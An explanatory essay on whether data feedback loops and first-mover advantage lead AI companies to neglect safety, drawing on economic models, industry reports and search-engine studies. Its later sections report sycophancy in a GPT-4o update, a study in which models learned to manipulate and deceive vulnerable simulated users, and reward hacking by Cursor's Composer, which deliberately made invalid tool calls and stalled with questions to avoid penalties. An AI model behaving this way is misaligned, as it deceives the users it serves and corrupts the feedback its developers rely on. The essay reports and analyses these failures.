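# Data feedback loops, first-mover advantage and underinvestment in AI safety

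## What is the argument that data leads make AI companies neglect safety?

In a data feedback loop, use of a product yields data, the data improve the product, and the better product attracts more use. A chatbot company, for example, can train its next version on users' corrections to its answers, and the better version may attract more users. Economists disagree about how well these loops protect a market leader from its rivals. The safety worry is that if the first company to launch gains a lasting lead, every company has a reason to launch before it knows whether its system is safe.

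Suppose two companies have chatbots of about the same quality, and neither has tested its system much. Each could launch today, or spend six months looking for and fixing dangerous behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a poison or confident but bad medical advice. If both wait, they enter the market together with safer products, and neither loses ground to the other. If only one waits, its rival spends those six months collecting conversations that the cautious company doesn't have. Managers at both companies understand this and know that their rivals do too.

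The argument that both will launch has five steps:

1. Data from users improve the product. Hagiu and Wright (2023), in *Data‐enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, separate two ways in which this happens. In across-user learning, a company pools its users' data to improve the product for everyone: a chatbot gets better at tax questions because thousands of people have asked it tax questions. In within-user learning, the product improves for one person from that person's own data, as when an assistant picks up how its owner likes emails to sound.
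2. The improvement gives the company a lead that lasts. Rivals without users can't collect the same data, and users may not want to move. A switching cost is what a user loses in time, money or personalisation by moving to another provider; Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, gives the example of having to learn a new software package. Lock-in is a state in which users, or a whole market, stay with the early leader even when a rival offers something as good. An office might keep its AI assistant because the staff have built three years of templates around it, though a rival's would now do the job equally well.
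3. A lasting lead rewards early launch. First-mover advantage is the extra market share or profit that a company keeps because it launched before its rivals. If two equally good chatbots would have split the market evenly after a joint launch, and the earlier one instead keeps 70 percent, its first-mover advantage is 20 percentage points.
4. Early launch and speed come at the expense of safety. Testing takes months, and engineers who are hunting for faults aren't adding features.
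5. Rivals who all respond to the reward end up with less safety than they would jointly choose.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. For example, user data might greatly improve a chatbot without giving its developer a lasting lead, if a rival can reach the same quality in a few weeks using other data.

The lead can also come from sources other than data. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), an economic model of when rival companies release risky AI, also lists switching costs, the rising cost of training a leading model, and an "intelligence feedback loop", in which a lab uses its best model to help build the next one. The intelligence loop fits the argument a little awkwardly. A lab needs customers to get customer data, but it can use its best model internally without selling it, so the loop is a reason to work fast but not much of a reason to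 release early.

### Why both companies launch

Some invented numbers make the last step easier to check. Suppose the two chatbot companies expect these profits, in millions of dollars, with company A's figure first:

| | B tests for six months | B launches now |
|---|---|---|
| A tests for six months | 100, 100 | 40, 120 |
| A launches now | 120, 40 | 70, 70 |

If B tests, A earns 100 by testing and 120 by launching. If B launches, A earns 40 by testing and 70 by launching. Launching now is therefore A's dominant strategy, meaning it earns A more whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both launch and each earns 70, although each would earn 100 if both tested. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium because neither company can do better by changing only its own choice. If A alone went back to testing, its earnings would fall from 70 to 40.

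This is a collective action problem. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) uses the term for a situation in which everyone would do better if everyone cooperated, but each party believes it is better off defecting. In overfishing, for example, each boat gains from a bigger catch, but together the boats deplete the fish. When rivals sacrifice safety in this way, people usually call the result a race to the bottom.

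The result depends on the numbers. If the profit from launching alone falls from 120 to 90, launching is no longer dominant, and each company will test or launch according to what it expects its rival to do. Both companies testing and both launching are then Nash equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what the companies believe about each other. Choi and colleagues find both this pattern and the one with dominant launching in their model. The difference matters to anyone who wants to prevent the race, because a believable promise to wait is enough to make the rival wait too when a lone launch pays 90, but when it pays 120, the rival will respond to the same promise by launching alone.

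### Too little safety by whose measure?

The companies in the table earn a joint profit of 140 when they could have earned 200. That shortfall is one benchmark for "too little safety", but it excludes the effects on everyone else.

The people it leaves out may suffer external harm, the part of the damage from an unsafe system that its developer does not pay for. If a chatbot helps a fraudster steal $10 million and the developer pays $2 million in compensation, the external harm is $8 million. Social welfare, the other benchmark, counts both the external harm and what users gain beyond the price they pay.

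The two benchmarks can disagree. Change the example so that each company earns 110 when both launch now and 100 when both test. The companies' joint profit is now 20 higher with haste, and they have no collective action problem at all. But suppose that untested chatbots do $90 million of external harm that six months of testing would have prevented, and that users gain $30 million from having the product early. Then the early launch costs society $40 million on balance (20 plus 30, minus 90). An agreement between the two companies does nothing about this, because they both like things as they are. Only something that changes what they pay for harm, or what the law lets them release, would help. (The gap can also run the other way. If users gain a great deal that the company can't charge for, a company may be more cautious than society would like.)

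Choi and colleagues therefore define a race to the bottom in two ways. In both, the two companies launch early even though joint profit (in one definition) or social welfare (in the other) would be highest if neither did. A claim that competition makes AI companies underinvest in safety is hard to assess without knowing which definition is meant.

Companies can neglect safety by launching too early, or by spending too little on safety research and testing whenever they launch. Delay alone doesn't ensure more safety work, since a company could spend an extra year making its model more capable. Choi and colleagues model only the launch date and say they leave out safety spending. Other models deal with spending. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) credits Armstrong and colleagues (2016) with showing how the value of arriving first can weaken safety incentives, and Bueno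 de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) with showing that splitting an industry among more companies shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed. The data loop most directly affects the launch date, since data start to arrive when users do. It affects research budgets less directly, through the general pressure to be quick.

### Where the argument came from

Most of the reasoning is older than chatbots. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson blamed insecure software on incentives at least as much as on engineering. Software markets often have network effects, meaning a product becomes more valuable to each user as others adopt it. They also have high switching costs, and products that are expensive to write and cheap to copy. Anderson argued that these features together tend to produce one dominant company, so entering the market quickly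 matters enormously. He concluded that in many such markets it was "perfectly rational" to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3".

Anderson also argued that weak security, besides saving time, helped a company establish an operating system. The company needed outside programmers to write applications for it, and strict security would have made their work harder. People sometimes date the field of security economics to a talk Anderson gave that December, though Anderson later wrote in *Security Economics* that the story was more complex.

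The precedent is good evidence of a link between winner-take-all markets and haste. It is weaker evidence for the data loop, because it depends mostly on network effects and switching costs and little on learning from users. And "get it right by version 3" assumes that version 3 can repair any harm version 1 did, which may not be true of a system that can cause irreversible harm.

The economist Joshua Gans, writing with Agrawal and Goldfarb (2017), brought data into the argument in *The Trade-Off Every AI Company Will Make*. Machines learn faster from real use, so each company has to decide when its product is good enough to finish learning on customers. The decision was easy for Google's Inbox, an email program that suggested short replies. Many users liked the feature even when 70 percent of the suggestions were useless, because a bad suggestion only took up some space on the screen. Tesla's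 decision was harder, because to find out how well its cars drove themselves, it had to let them do so on real roads with customers inside. In both cases, the company weighs faster learning against damage to its own brand and customers. It would face that choice even without competitors, and Gans and his co-authors were not considering a race.

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their 2019 paper, added competition to the argument. A company that cuts its spending on safety to move faster improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut too. The paper includes data, hardware and research talent among the scarce resources that an early company can acquire before its rivals. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary for general readers, describes a company that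 releases an image-recognition model without properly testing it in the real world, for fear that a competitor will release one first.

Askell and colleagues say that their main premise, a first-mover advantage in AI, "may not be true", and that they are analysing "more pessimistic scenarios that involve at least a moderate first mover advantage". If the advantage is weak, companies gain less from speed and have less reason to give up safety for it.

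*First Movers Advantages* (Montgomery and Lieberman, 1988), the review that popularised the term, noted that latecomers can free-ride on the pioneer's investment, wait until it is clearer what works, and enter when the technology changes sharply. Almost four decades later, Lieberman said that "on balance, first-movers don't do well", in an interview for UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*. Pioneers had looked more successful than they were partly because the samples left out those that had failed. The same article describes a 1993 study by Golder and Tellis, which found that nearly half of market pioneers failed. Another study found that Europe's 2G mobile pioneers lost their advantage in both market share and profit when 3G arrived, which suggests that a leader in a technology changing as fast as AI could lose its advantage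 too.

In *Data-enabled learning*, a 2021 policy article, Hagiu and Wright judge that network effects from data are usually weaker than ordinary network effects and less likely to cause lock-in. The argument about safety can still hold, because managers choose launch dates based on the advantage they expect, and even a mistaken expectation can start a race. In Boston University's *When Data Can Give You a Competitive Edge—and When It Can’t*, Hagiu observes that many executives believe customer data can give them an unbeatable edge, and that this thinking is "usually wrong".

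By 2026 the argument had reached the heads of the leading AI companies. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), published the same month, presents a formal model of when rival AI companies could sustain such a slowdown.

### Why drug makers don't race in the same way

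Drug companies also often gain a lot from being first, because a patent can keep rivals from selling a medicine for years. Yet they usually test their drugs before selling them. A first-mover advantage therefore can't be enough by itself to cause a race to the bottom on safety. The argument about AI must also show that whatever restrains drug companies is weaker for AI companies.

Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation, which they don't test, is that companies in established industries bear more of the cost of their own safety failures. Regulation is a large part of the reason. A drug company generally can't sell a new medicine until a regulator has approved it, so skipping the trials would not speed up the launch. Patients who are harmed can sue. Doctors and insurers can read the trial results, so a company with a dangerous drug loses sales and reputation. Drug makers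 still hurry, but they all have to meet the same standard. OpenAI's summary points out that airlines as a whole even benefit commercially from governments' vigilance about safety.

Anderson uses cash-machine fraud as evidence that liability matters. When a customer in the United States disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless, and epidemics of fraud followed. American banks suffered much less fraud while spending less on security, because they spent the money more effectively.

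Anderson takes the need for informed buyers from George Akerlof's analysis of used cars. Suppose a market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000, and only the sellers can tell them apart. Buyers at first offer the average, $2,000. Nobody sells a good car at that price, so buyers learn to expect a bad one, and the price falls to $1,000. If buyers of AI systems can't tell a safe one from an unsafe one, a company that pays for safety has the same trouble recovering the cost.

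Askell and colleagues argue that buyers mostly can't tell how risky an AI system is, and that developers often have trouble measuring the risk themselves. Many of the victims aren't buyers. When a court uses software to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, a biased estimate harms the defendant, who didn't choose the software. The damage from a large enough disaster could also exceed what any company or insurer can pay, which leaves the developer with little reason to worry about the part beyond its means. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly argues that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that those that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind those that put speed first.

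Regulation has changed more than any other restraint since 2019, when Askell and colleagues found little of it aimed at AI. The European Union now has an AI Act that regulates systems according to risk, but Choi and colleagues note that the European Commission has proposed delaying parts of it until 2027.

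## How much does data from users improve an AI system?

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, gets most of its ability before it has any users. In pre-training, the developer trains it to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, mostly from the internet. Any company with enough money and computing power can do this without customers. Data from users matter later, when the developer adjusts the model to give the kind of replies people want. The strength of the data feedback loop depends on how much these data improve the model at that stage.

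### From a conversation to a new model

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a letter to a landlord, dislikes the result, asks for a firmer version and copies that one. The company logs the exchange. If the user clicks thumbs-down on the first letter and thumbs-up on the second, the clicks are explicit feedback. The request for another version and the copying are implicit feedback, because the company can guess from them which letter was better even though the user wasn't trying to rate anything.

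Most people seldom rate anything, so implicit feedback is more plentiful, but it is also cruder. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to building such a loop for a code-writing tool, counts a suggestion as accepted if the programmer presses the Tab key and as rejected if ten seconds pass without it. This rule records a rejection even if the programmer has left the desk without deciding.

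Next the company filters its logs. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does this for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta's software removes conversations that raise privacy or safety problems and prunes near-duplicates. It also limits any one character to 3 percent of the sample, so that a few popular characters don't dominate the training.

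Paid annotators then compare pairs of replies and mark the better one. The developer uses these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that scores replies by how much people would like them. The gap between two replies' scores gives the predicted chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring one. That chance is 50 percent when the scores are equal and about 73 percent when they differ by 1.

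A simple way to use the scores is to have the chatbot write several replies to each logged prompt, keep the highest-scoring one, and train the chatbot on it. This is a form of fine-tuning, which means further training on selected examples. Reinforcement learning uses the scores more directly, by adjusting the chatbot so that replies that the reward model scores highly become more likely.

Before releasing a new model, Meta runs a live comparison, or A/B test. It typically gives the new model to a random 10 percent of users for a week and compares them with another random 10 percent who still have the old one. If the new model does better, Meta releases it to everyone and starts logging again.

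A company also needs permission to train on conversations. In 2025 OpenAI's terms let it train on chats from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opted out, and on business customers' data only if the customer opted in. Anthropic generally kept consumer chats out of training until August 2025, when it began asking people on its consumer plans whether it could use theirs. It keeps the chats of those who agree for up to five years. A company that sells mainly to businesses on terms like OpenAI's benefits much less from the data feedback loop than its volume of use would suggest.

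### Fifteen versions of Meta's characters

Meta started from Llama 3.1, its own general-purpose model, and had built seven versions of the character model by the public launch in July 2024. It released eight more by April 2025. Meta aimed for engagement, which it measured by breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of days in the test period on which people used the product, and depth is how much they used it if they used it at all.

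Seven of the eight versions released after the launch increased both breadth and depth in their A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8 percent in breadth and 19.4 percent in depth, which is a lot for a week-long test on a product with millions of users.

Only part of this comes from users' data, though. The main reward signal came from paid annotators' judgements. Letting characters make pictures on request raised breadth by 1.7 percent, and a change of training algorithm raised it by another 1.5 percent. The paper also highlights a fall in how often characters broke their instructions, from 26.6 percent in the second version to 5.8 percent in the eighth. But the rate had already fallen to 7.5 percent in the seventh version, before the public launch, so the public's conversations can't explain most of the fall.

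An experiment by Nie and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of user data. They trained two copies of the same model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. The copy with fresh prompts got 10.6 percent more depth and 1.6 percent more breadth. Because both copies had data from users, the experiment measures the advantage of fresh data over older data. It doesn't show what a company with no users would lack.

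The reward models also lost accuracy quickly. One trained on comparisons up to September 2024 picked the reply that annotators preferred in 72.5 percent of September's cases but only 57.5 percent of December's. Random guessing would score 50 percent. A model trained on data up to December scored 74.2 percent on the December cases. A large archive of old conversations may therefore be worth less than a smaller stream of new ones, which affects how long a lead in data can last.

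The gains in engagement came with losses in other abilities. By the seventh version, the score on a test of difficult mathematics had fallen from Llama's 68.0 percent to 50.5, and on a test of basic programming from 86.0 to 66.6. These losses may not have mattered to Meta, since few people ask a chat character to write code. But saying that user data improve a product can only mean that they improve what the company measures and trains for.

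Meta runs automatic safety classifiers on characters, prompts and replies, and a new model has to pass automated tests and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) before release. The paper reports that wrongful refusals of harmless requests fell from over 20 percent to under 5 percent on users' prompts. It gives no matching figure for harmful replies that got through, so it's hard to tell whether the characters became safer or only more willing to answer.

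### Accepted and rejected code

Programmers give clearer feedback than people who are chatting for fun, because they either keep a piece of code or they don't. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, uses this to train Tab, a model that suggests the programmer's next edit. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. In September 2025 Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained the training with a simplified reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one that the programmer rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

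0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

This is positive only when *p* is above 25 percent, so training pushes the model to stay silent when its chances are lower.

The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions barely changed. If the old model made 100 suggestions and programmers accepted 30, the new one would make 79 and they would again accept about 30. The gain was almost entirely in showing people fewer suggestions they didn't want, which is useful but different from being able to write code that the old model couldn't.

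The method needs a constant supply of users because its mathematics holds only for suggestions made by the current version of the model. Each adjustment therefore requires new data. Cursor releases a new version, collects users' reactions to it and adjusts the model again, a cycle that took one and a half to two hours.

By March 2026 Cursor was doing the same for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks, and could release a new version every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Composer's edits stayed in the programmers' code 2.28 percent more often and that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent. They don't give the size of the test or a margin of error. Improvements this small could add up over many rounds, but they don't show how long the improvements continue.

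Cursor also relies heavily on sources other than its users. According to Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2*, the company built its next model on Kimi K2.5, which anyone can download. It continued the pre-training with more code, then used reinforcement learning in a close imitation of its own editor. Jackson and colleagues say that such simulations have worked very well for coding, and that the hardest thing to simulate is the person giving the instructions. If so, a rival without users would find that person's reactions hardest to replace.

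### Evidence from search engines

Meta and Cursor changed several things at once, and neither has published a test of the same model with and without users' data. Search engines offer cleaner evidence. When someone searches for "cheap flights Lisbon" and clicks the third result, the click is evidence that the result should rank higher for the next person. A researcher can remove some of those clicks and see how the results change.

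*How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) describes an April 2020 experiment with Cliqz, a small German search engine. Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and produced results for 5,000 queries using twelve different amounts of data, from 0.1 percent of its records to all of them. People who didn't know where the results came from then rated a sample of them, covering 493 queries.

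For popular queries, quality stopped improving once Cliqz used about 20 percent of its data, and raters liked the results about as much as Google's. For rare queries, quality was much lower and still improving when Cliqz used all its data. People typed each rare query only about once a week, but together these queries made up 74 percent of traffic. A small engine can therefore match the leader on popular queries and still disappoint users on most searches.

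Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, find a much smaller benefit for Microsoft's Bing. They followed 43,991 search terms that were new to Bing and measured how the click-through rate (the share of searches in which people click on a result) changed as searches accumulated. Each doubling of the data adds roughly the same amount to the rate, so each additional search helps less. On their estimated curve, going from 1 search to 100 adds about 3 percentage points, and the next 3 points take roughly 4,000 more searches. They calculate that access to all of Google's data would raise Bing's overall click-through rate from 23.5 to 24.8 percent. They call this part of their work more speculative than the rest because it relies on strong assumptions and extrapolates from new search terms to established ones.

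These results are less contradictory than they look. Bing has far more users than Cliqz had, so a query that was almost unknown to Cliqz may be one that Bing has seen hundreds of times. The next piece of data is worth a lot to a company that has little and not much to a company that has plenty. (Clicks and human ratings are also different measures of quality, so one can't compare the sizes directly.)

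For the loop to continue, the better product must also attract more use. Allcott and colleagues tested this in a field experiment with 2,354 people who had installed a browser extension. They paid some Google users to switch to Bing for two weeks, and the extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's results for some of them. These people rated Bing's quality lower, but Bing's market share among them was only 3.4 percentage points lower. The estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could be anywhere from zero to a 9-point drop. When the researchers simulated giving Bing all of Google's data, Google's market share stayed at 88.9 percent.

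*Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities* (Lei, Chen and Sen, 2026) describes an experiment in China with a smaller company whose app had been borrowing search suggestions from the market leader. The borrowed suggestions were removed for 108 days for a random part of the 2.3 million users in the experiment. Clicks on suggestions fell by 4.6 percent on average. The loss was 8 to 9 percent in the first three weeks and about half that by the end, and it shrank most for queries on which the company had gathered more searches of its own. So data from users improved the product within months. The result also counts against the idea of a lasting lead, because the smaller company recovered about half of its initial loss during the experiment.

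The two kinds of learning that Hagiu and Wright distinguish can also reinforce each other. In *Complementarities in learning from data*, Schäfer and Sapi (2023) studied searches on Yahoo and found that the engine learned more efficiently from its users as a group when it had more data on each of them. A click on a result for "jaguar" is more informative if the engine has a record showing that the person usually reads about cars. A company with long histories for each user may therefore have a bigger advantage than its number of searches suggests.

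Chiou and Tucker, by contrast, found little evidence that search results got worse when search engines, under pressure from the European Commission, shortened the time they kept their logs. This may be because the engines lost only their oldest data. Meta's experience with stale prompts supports this explanation.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to chatbots. Cliqz did badly on rare queries because it had very few clicks to learn from, whereas a language model can often use what it learned in pre-training to answer a question nobody has asked before. Rare queries should therefore be less of a problem for a new chatbot company than they were for Cliqz. But a company can learn much more about what a user wanted from a chat than from a click.

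### When users approve of the wrong thing

Training on feedback rewards whatever gets approval, which can make a system worse in ways that its scores don't show. The twelfth version of Meta's chatbot is a mild example. The reward model that Meta had trained on users' conversations preferred the new version's replies to the old one's 70.7 percent of the time, an unusually high rate, but depth fell by 2.9 percent among real users. Meta had trained the chatbot so heavily to satisfy the reward model that it was exploiting that model's errors. One visible sign was its overuse of emojis. Meta has since treated a preference rate above 65 percent as a warning sign.

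Meta caught that mistake because users liked the result less, but a fault that users like is harder to catch. Nie and colleagues noticed that people tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them and wishing them good night. A model trained to predict thumbs-up therefore learned to favour flattery. Meta decided not to use such models directly in reinforcement learning, and used them only as an extra score when choosing examples for fine-tuning.

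OpenAI had already run into the problem on a larger scale. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model markedly sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

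The tests before release didn't stop it. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of those required for a launch measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, the users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluations and the A/B test. By Sunday, two days after completing the release, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

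The A/B test was a poor safeguard here because it measured much the same thing as the new reward, namely whether people liked the replies. OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since promised to block a launch over problems of this kind even when the A/B results are good. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

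A laboratory study suggests that training on user feedback can produce worse behavior than flattery. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were vulnerable to manipulation. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better ratings. Even when only 2 percent of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

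An average over all users can hide the manipulation of a small minority. Suppose a chatbot has a million users and manipulates 20,000 of them. A reviewer who reads 100 random conversations, one per user, will on average see two of the victims, and may not recognise the manipulation in either. The victims' ratings would hide the problem further, because the model has learned to manipulate them in ways that earn good ratings. The study shows that ordinary training on feedback can produce manipulation without anyone intending it, but not how often commercial chatbots manipulate people, because its users were simulated and the researchers chose how vulnerable they were.

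### Failures that only use reveals

Feedback can also make a system safer, because users find faults that the developer didn't think to test for. Meta learned from its traffic that its characters often answered in English when people wrote in Hindi. After it collected examples and retrained the model, the failure rate on a set of hard cases fell from 75 percent to 1.5 percent. Similarly, OpenAI says that real use of GPT-4o helps it spot subtle problems that its own tests miss.

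Cursor's engineers found the same with reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward without doing what its developer wanted. Cursor had been discarding cases in which Composer made an invalid request to a software tool. Composer learned to make invalid requests on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because it wasn't penalized for discarded cases. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed both habits and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with among real users than in a simulation, because people who are trying to get work done will complain, and each attempt then alerts the developer to a problem to fix.

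That argument is persuasive for code, where a bad result soon annoys the person who asked for it. It works less well for sycophancy, which pleased the people it affected, and it doesn't work at all for deliberate misuse, since a fraudster who gets a convincing phishing email from a chatbot may well click thumbs-up. Logs of real use can still help, because they contain the wordings and tricks that people try, and a company can use them to train a filter to recognise similar attempts. But the company first has to search the logs for abuse and label what it finds, which takes staff and time that the ordinary feedback loop doesn't require.

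## When does a lead in data last?

The company with the most users collects the most data, but its lead lasts only if the data keep its product ahead. That depends on how much each new batch of data improves the leader's product and its rivals' products, and on whether the rivals keep enough users to go on learning.

Suppose a chatbot's error rate is *n* to the power −0.3, where *n* is the number of users it has learned from. The exponent is invented, but the curve has a plausible shape, with errors falling quickly at first and then more slowly. One company starts with 10,000 users and another with 1,000, and both grow a hundredfold.

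| | Leader's error rate | Follower's error rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start (10,000 and 1,000 users) | 6.3% | 12.6% | 6.3 points |
| After growth (1,000,000 and 100,000 users) | 1.6% | 3.2% | 1.6 points |

The leader has ten times as many users as the follower throughout, and the follower makes about twice as many errors. But the difference gets harder to notice as both error rates fall. Someone who asks ten questions a day would at first get four or five more wrong answers a week from the follower, and later only about one more.

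When errors are serious, a product can keep becoming more valuable to customers even after its accuracy gains from more data have slowed. Hagiu and Wright's *Is knowledge power?* gives the example of Mobileye, which makes collision-warning systems for cars. A moderate amount of driving might get such a system to 90 percent accuracy, but reaching 99.99 percent would take far more. The last few points are worth the most because lives depend on how the system handles rare events such as a dust storm.

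The result also changes if learning never slows down. If every additional thousand users improved the product by one point of value, the lead would grow from 9 points to 900. The original curve does flatten, but this helps a follower only if it can still attract users. If the follower stayed at 1,000 users while the leader grew to a million, the gap in errors would widen to 11 points.

### How a challenger with less data can win

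In Hagiu and Wright's main model, an incumbent and a challenger compete on price for the same customers in each period. Each product has a stand-alone value *s*, which is its value without customer data, and a learning value *f*(*N*), which rises with *N*, the number of past periods in which the company won the customers. In the simplest version, all learning is across users and everyone buys from the company that makes the better offer, so the other company learns nothing in that period.

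Both companies look ahead, so what counts is a weighted average of present and future learning:

*L* = (1 − δ) × [*f*(*N*) + δ*f*(*N* + 1) + δ²*f*(*N* + 2) + …]

Here δ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures patience. At δ = 0.9, a dollar next period is worth 90 cents today. The company with the higher *s* + *L* wins all the customers, now and in every later period.

Suppose the two products have the same stand-alone value. The incumbent has learned all it can, and its learning is worth 10 per period. The challenger has no data, but its better algorithm would make its learning worth 8 after one period with customers and 14 after two or more. With δ at 0.9, *L* is 10 for the incumbent and about 12 for the challenger. The challenger wins immediately, even though its product is worse today, because it is willing to sell at a loss to get customers it can learn from. With δ at 0.5, its *L*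 is only 5.5 and the incumbent wins. A challenger therefore needs patient investors as well as a better algorithm.

The stock of data matters most when companies have identical learning curves and otherwise equally good products. The company with more data then wins and moves further ahead every period.

Progress that helps both companies can strengthen or weaken the incumbent. Hagiu and Wright consider an S-shaped curve, on which data add no value until a company has a minimum amount, then add value steadily, and finally add nothing more. If neither company has reached the minimum, a technique that brings both closer to it favours the incumbent, whose head start becomes useful sooner. If both are already on the rising part, a technique that brings both closer to the top favours the challenger, because the incumbent has less time to benefit from its lead. Pre-training on public text probably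 resembles the second case, since it makes a new chatbot fairly good before anyone has used it.

In this basic model, the company that creates the most value in the long run always wins. That is reassuring for competition policy but less so for safety, because a lead can reward an early launch whether or not the leader deserves to be ahead.

### When customers' expectations matter

In the model, the same company wins with within-user learning as with across-user learning, but it makes a smaller profit. Customers know that each purchase will tie them more closely to the company, so they demand a lower price. With across-user learning, no single customer's choice affects the next period's offers, so customers don't demand that discount.

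Customers' expectations alone can give one company an advantage when a product learns from both pooled data and each user's own history. Suppose two new assistants, A and B, are free, and a customer expects everyone else to choose A. She then has a reason to choose A too, because A will improve most from pooled data, and if she starts with B she will lose her personal history when she switches to A.

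Hagiu and Wright calculate that to overcome this, B would have to be better by δ times the value of pooled learning or of personal learning, whichever is smaller. If pooled learning is worth 10, personal learning is worth 4 on average and δ is 0.9, B has to be better by 3.6. If either kind of learning is worth nothing, expectations give A no advantage. They infer that Google probably benefits from real network effects in search, although Bing is free to try.

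An assistant with a memory also learns in both ways, so the same thing could happen with chatbots. But this requires customers to consider how much each product will improve and how many others will use it. In their policy article, Hagiu and Wright doubt that most consumers do this, because the learning happens out of sight. A newcomer can more easily win over people who simply pick the assistant that is better today.

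### Why data loops are usually weaker than network effects

The classified-ads site Craigslist shows how strong an ordinary network effect can be. Buyers go where the sellers are and vice versa, so a new site would start out nearly empty even if it had better features. Craigslist had no ratings or reviews, yet *Feedback loops and competitive advantage* (Hagiu, 2024) reports that it had about $660 million in revenue in 2021 with only 50 employees.

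A chatbot user, by contrast, benefits from other users only because their data improve the answers, and a rival can improve its answers in other ways. It can buy data, use public datasets or write a better algorithm. Hagiu and Wright also point out that a few large business customers, such as hospitals or law firms, can sometimes supply all the data a newcomer needs.

Data loops also tend to stop adding value sooner than ordinary network effects. One more seller on Craigslist is still useful to buyers when there are already a million, while one more click may not improve a search engine at all. Data loops also take continual work. Intuit's co-founder Scott Cook liked to say that products with ordinary network effects "get better while I sleep", but Meta and Cursor have to keep filtering their logs, retraining their models and testing the results.

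Rivals can copy some improvements without the data behind them. If a company learns from its users that a button belongs at the top of the screen, rivals can see the new position and copy it, but they can't see how a call centre has learned to match difficult callers with experienced staff.

A data loop can still be strong. TikTok's recommendations depend on what its own users watch and skip, and Hagiu and Wright think a rival would have no good substitute for those data. They also warn that people commonly confuse the benefits of data with ordinary network effects. Companies such as Amazon and Facebook have both, so observers may credit the data with a dominance that comes mostly from the network.

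### How a market can tip to one company

Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, reach a more worrying conclusion. In their model, two companies take turns investing in quality, and customers move toward the better product. A company that raises its quality by *x* pays

γ*x*²/2 + α*x*(1 − *D*)

where *D* is its market share in the previous period. The parameter γ measures how hard it is to innovate in general, and α measures how much user data help. If α is 0.8, the second part of the cost is 0.24 per unit of quality for a company with 70 percent of the market and 0.56 for its rival with 30 percent.

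The leader can improve more cheaply, so it gains customers, which makes its next improvement cheaper still. Prüfer and Schottmüller prove that, over a long enough time, almost any initial difference in quality causes the market to tip, meaning that one company comes to dominate and the weaker one never recovers.

After the market tips, neither company invests much. The rival knows that the leader could match any improvement at a lower cost, so it gives up. The leader knows this and can save its money. If the leader cares enough about future profits, it first pushes the rival out completely and then stops investing. From then on, its data mainly discourage the rival from returning. Any race would therefore happen before the market tips, while both companies can still win.

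The result differs from the worked example above mainly because quality in this model has no upper limit. Prüfer and Schottmüller say that if there were a limit, the leader would eventually get close to it and a follower that still had some customers would catch up. It is hard to say whether AI products will get near such a limit. An assistant that answers everyday questions may already be close to it for many people, but one that does scientific research could keep improving for a long time.

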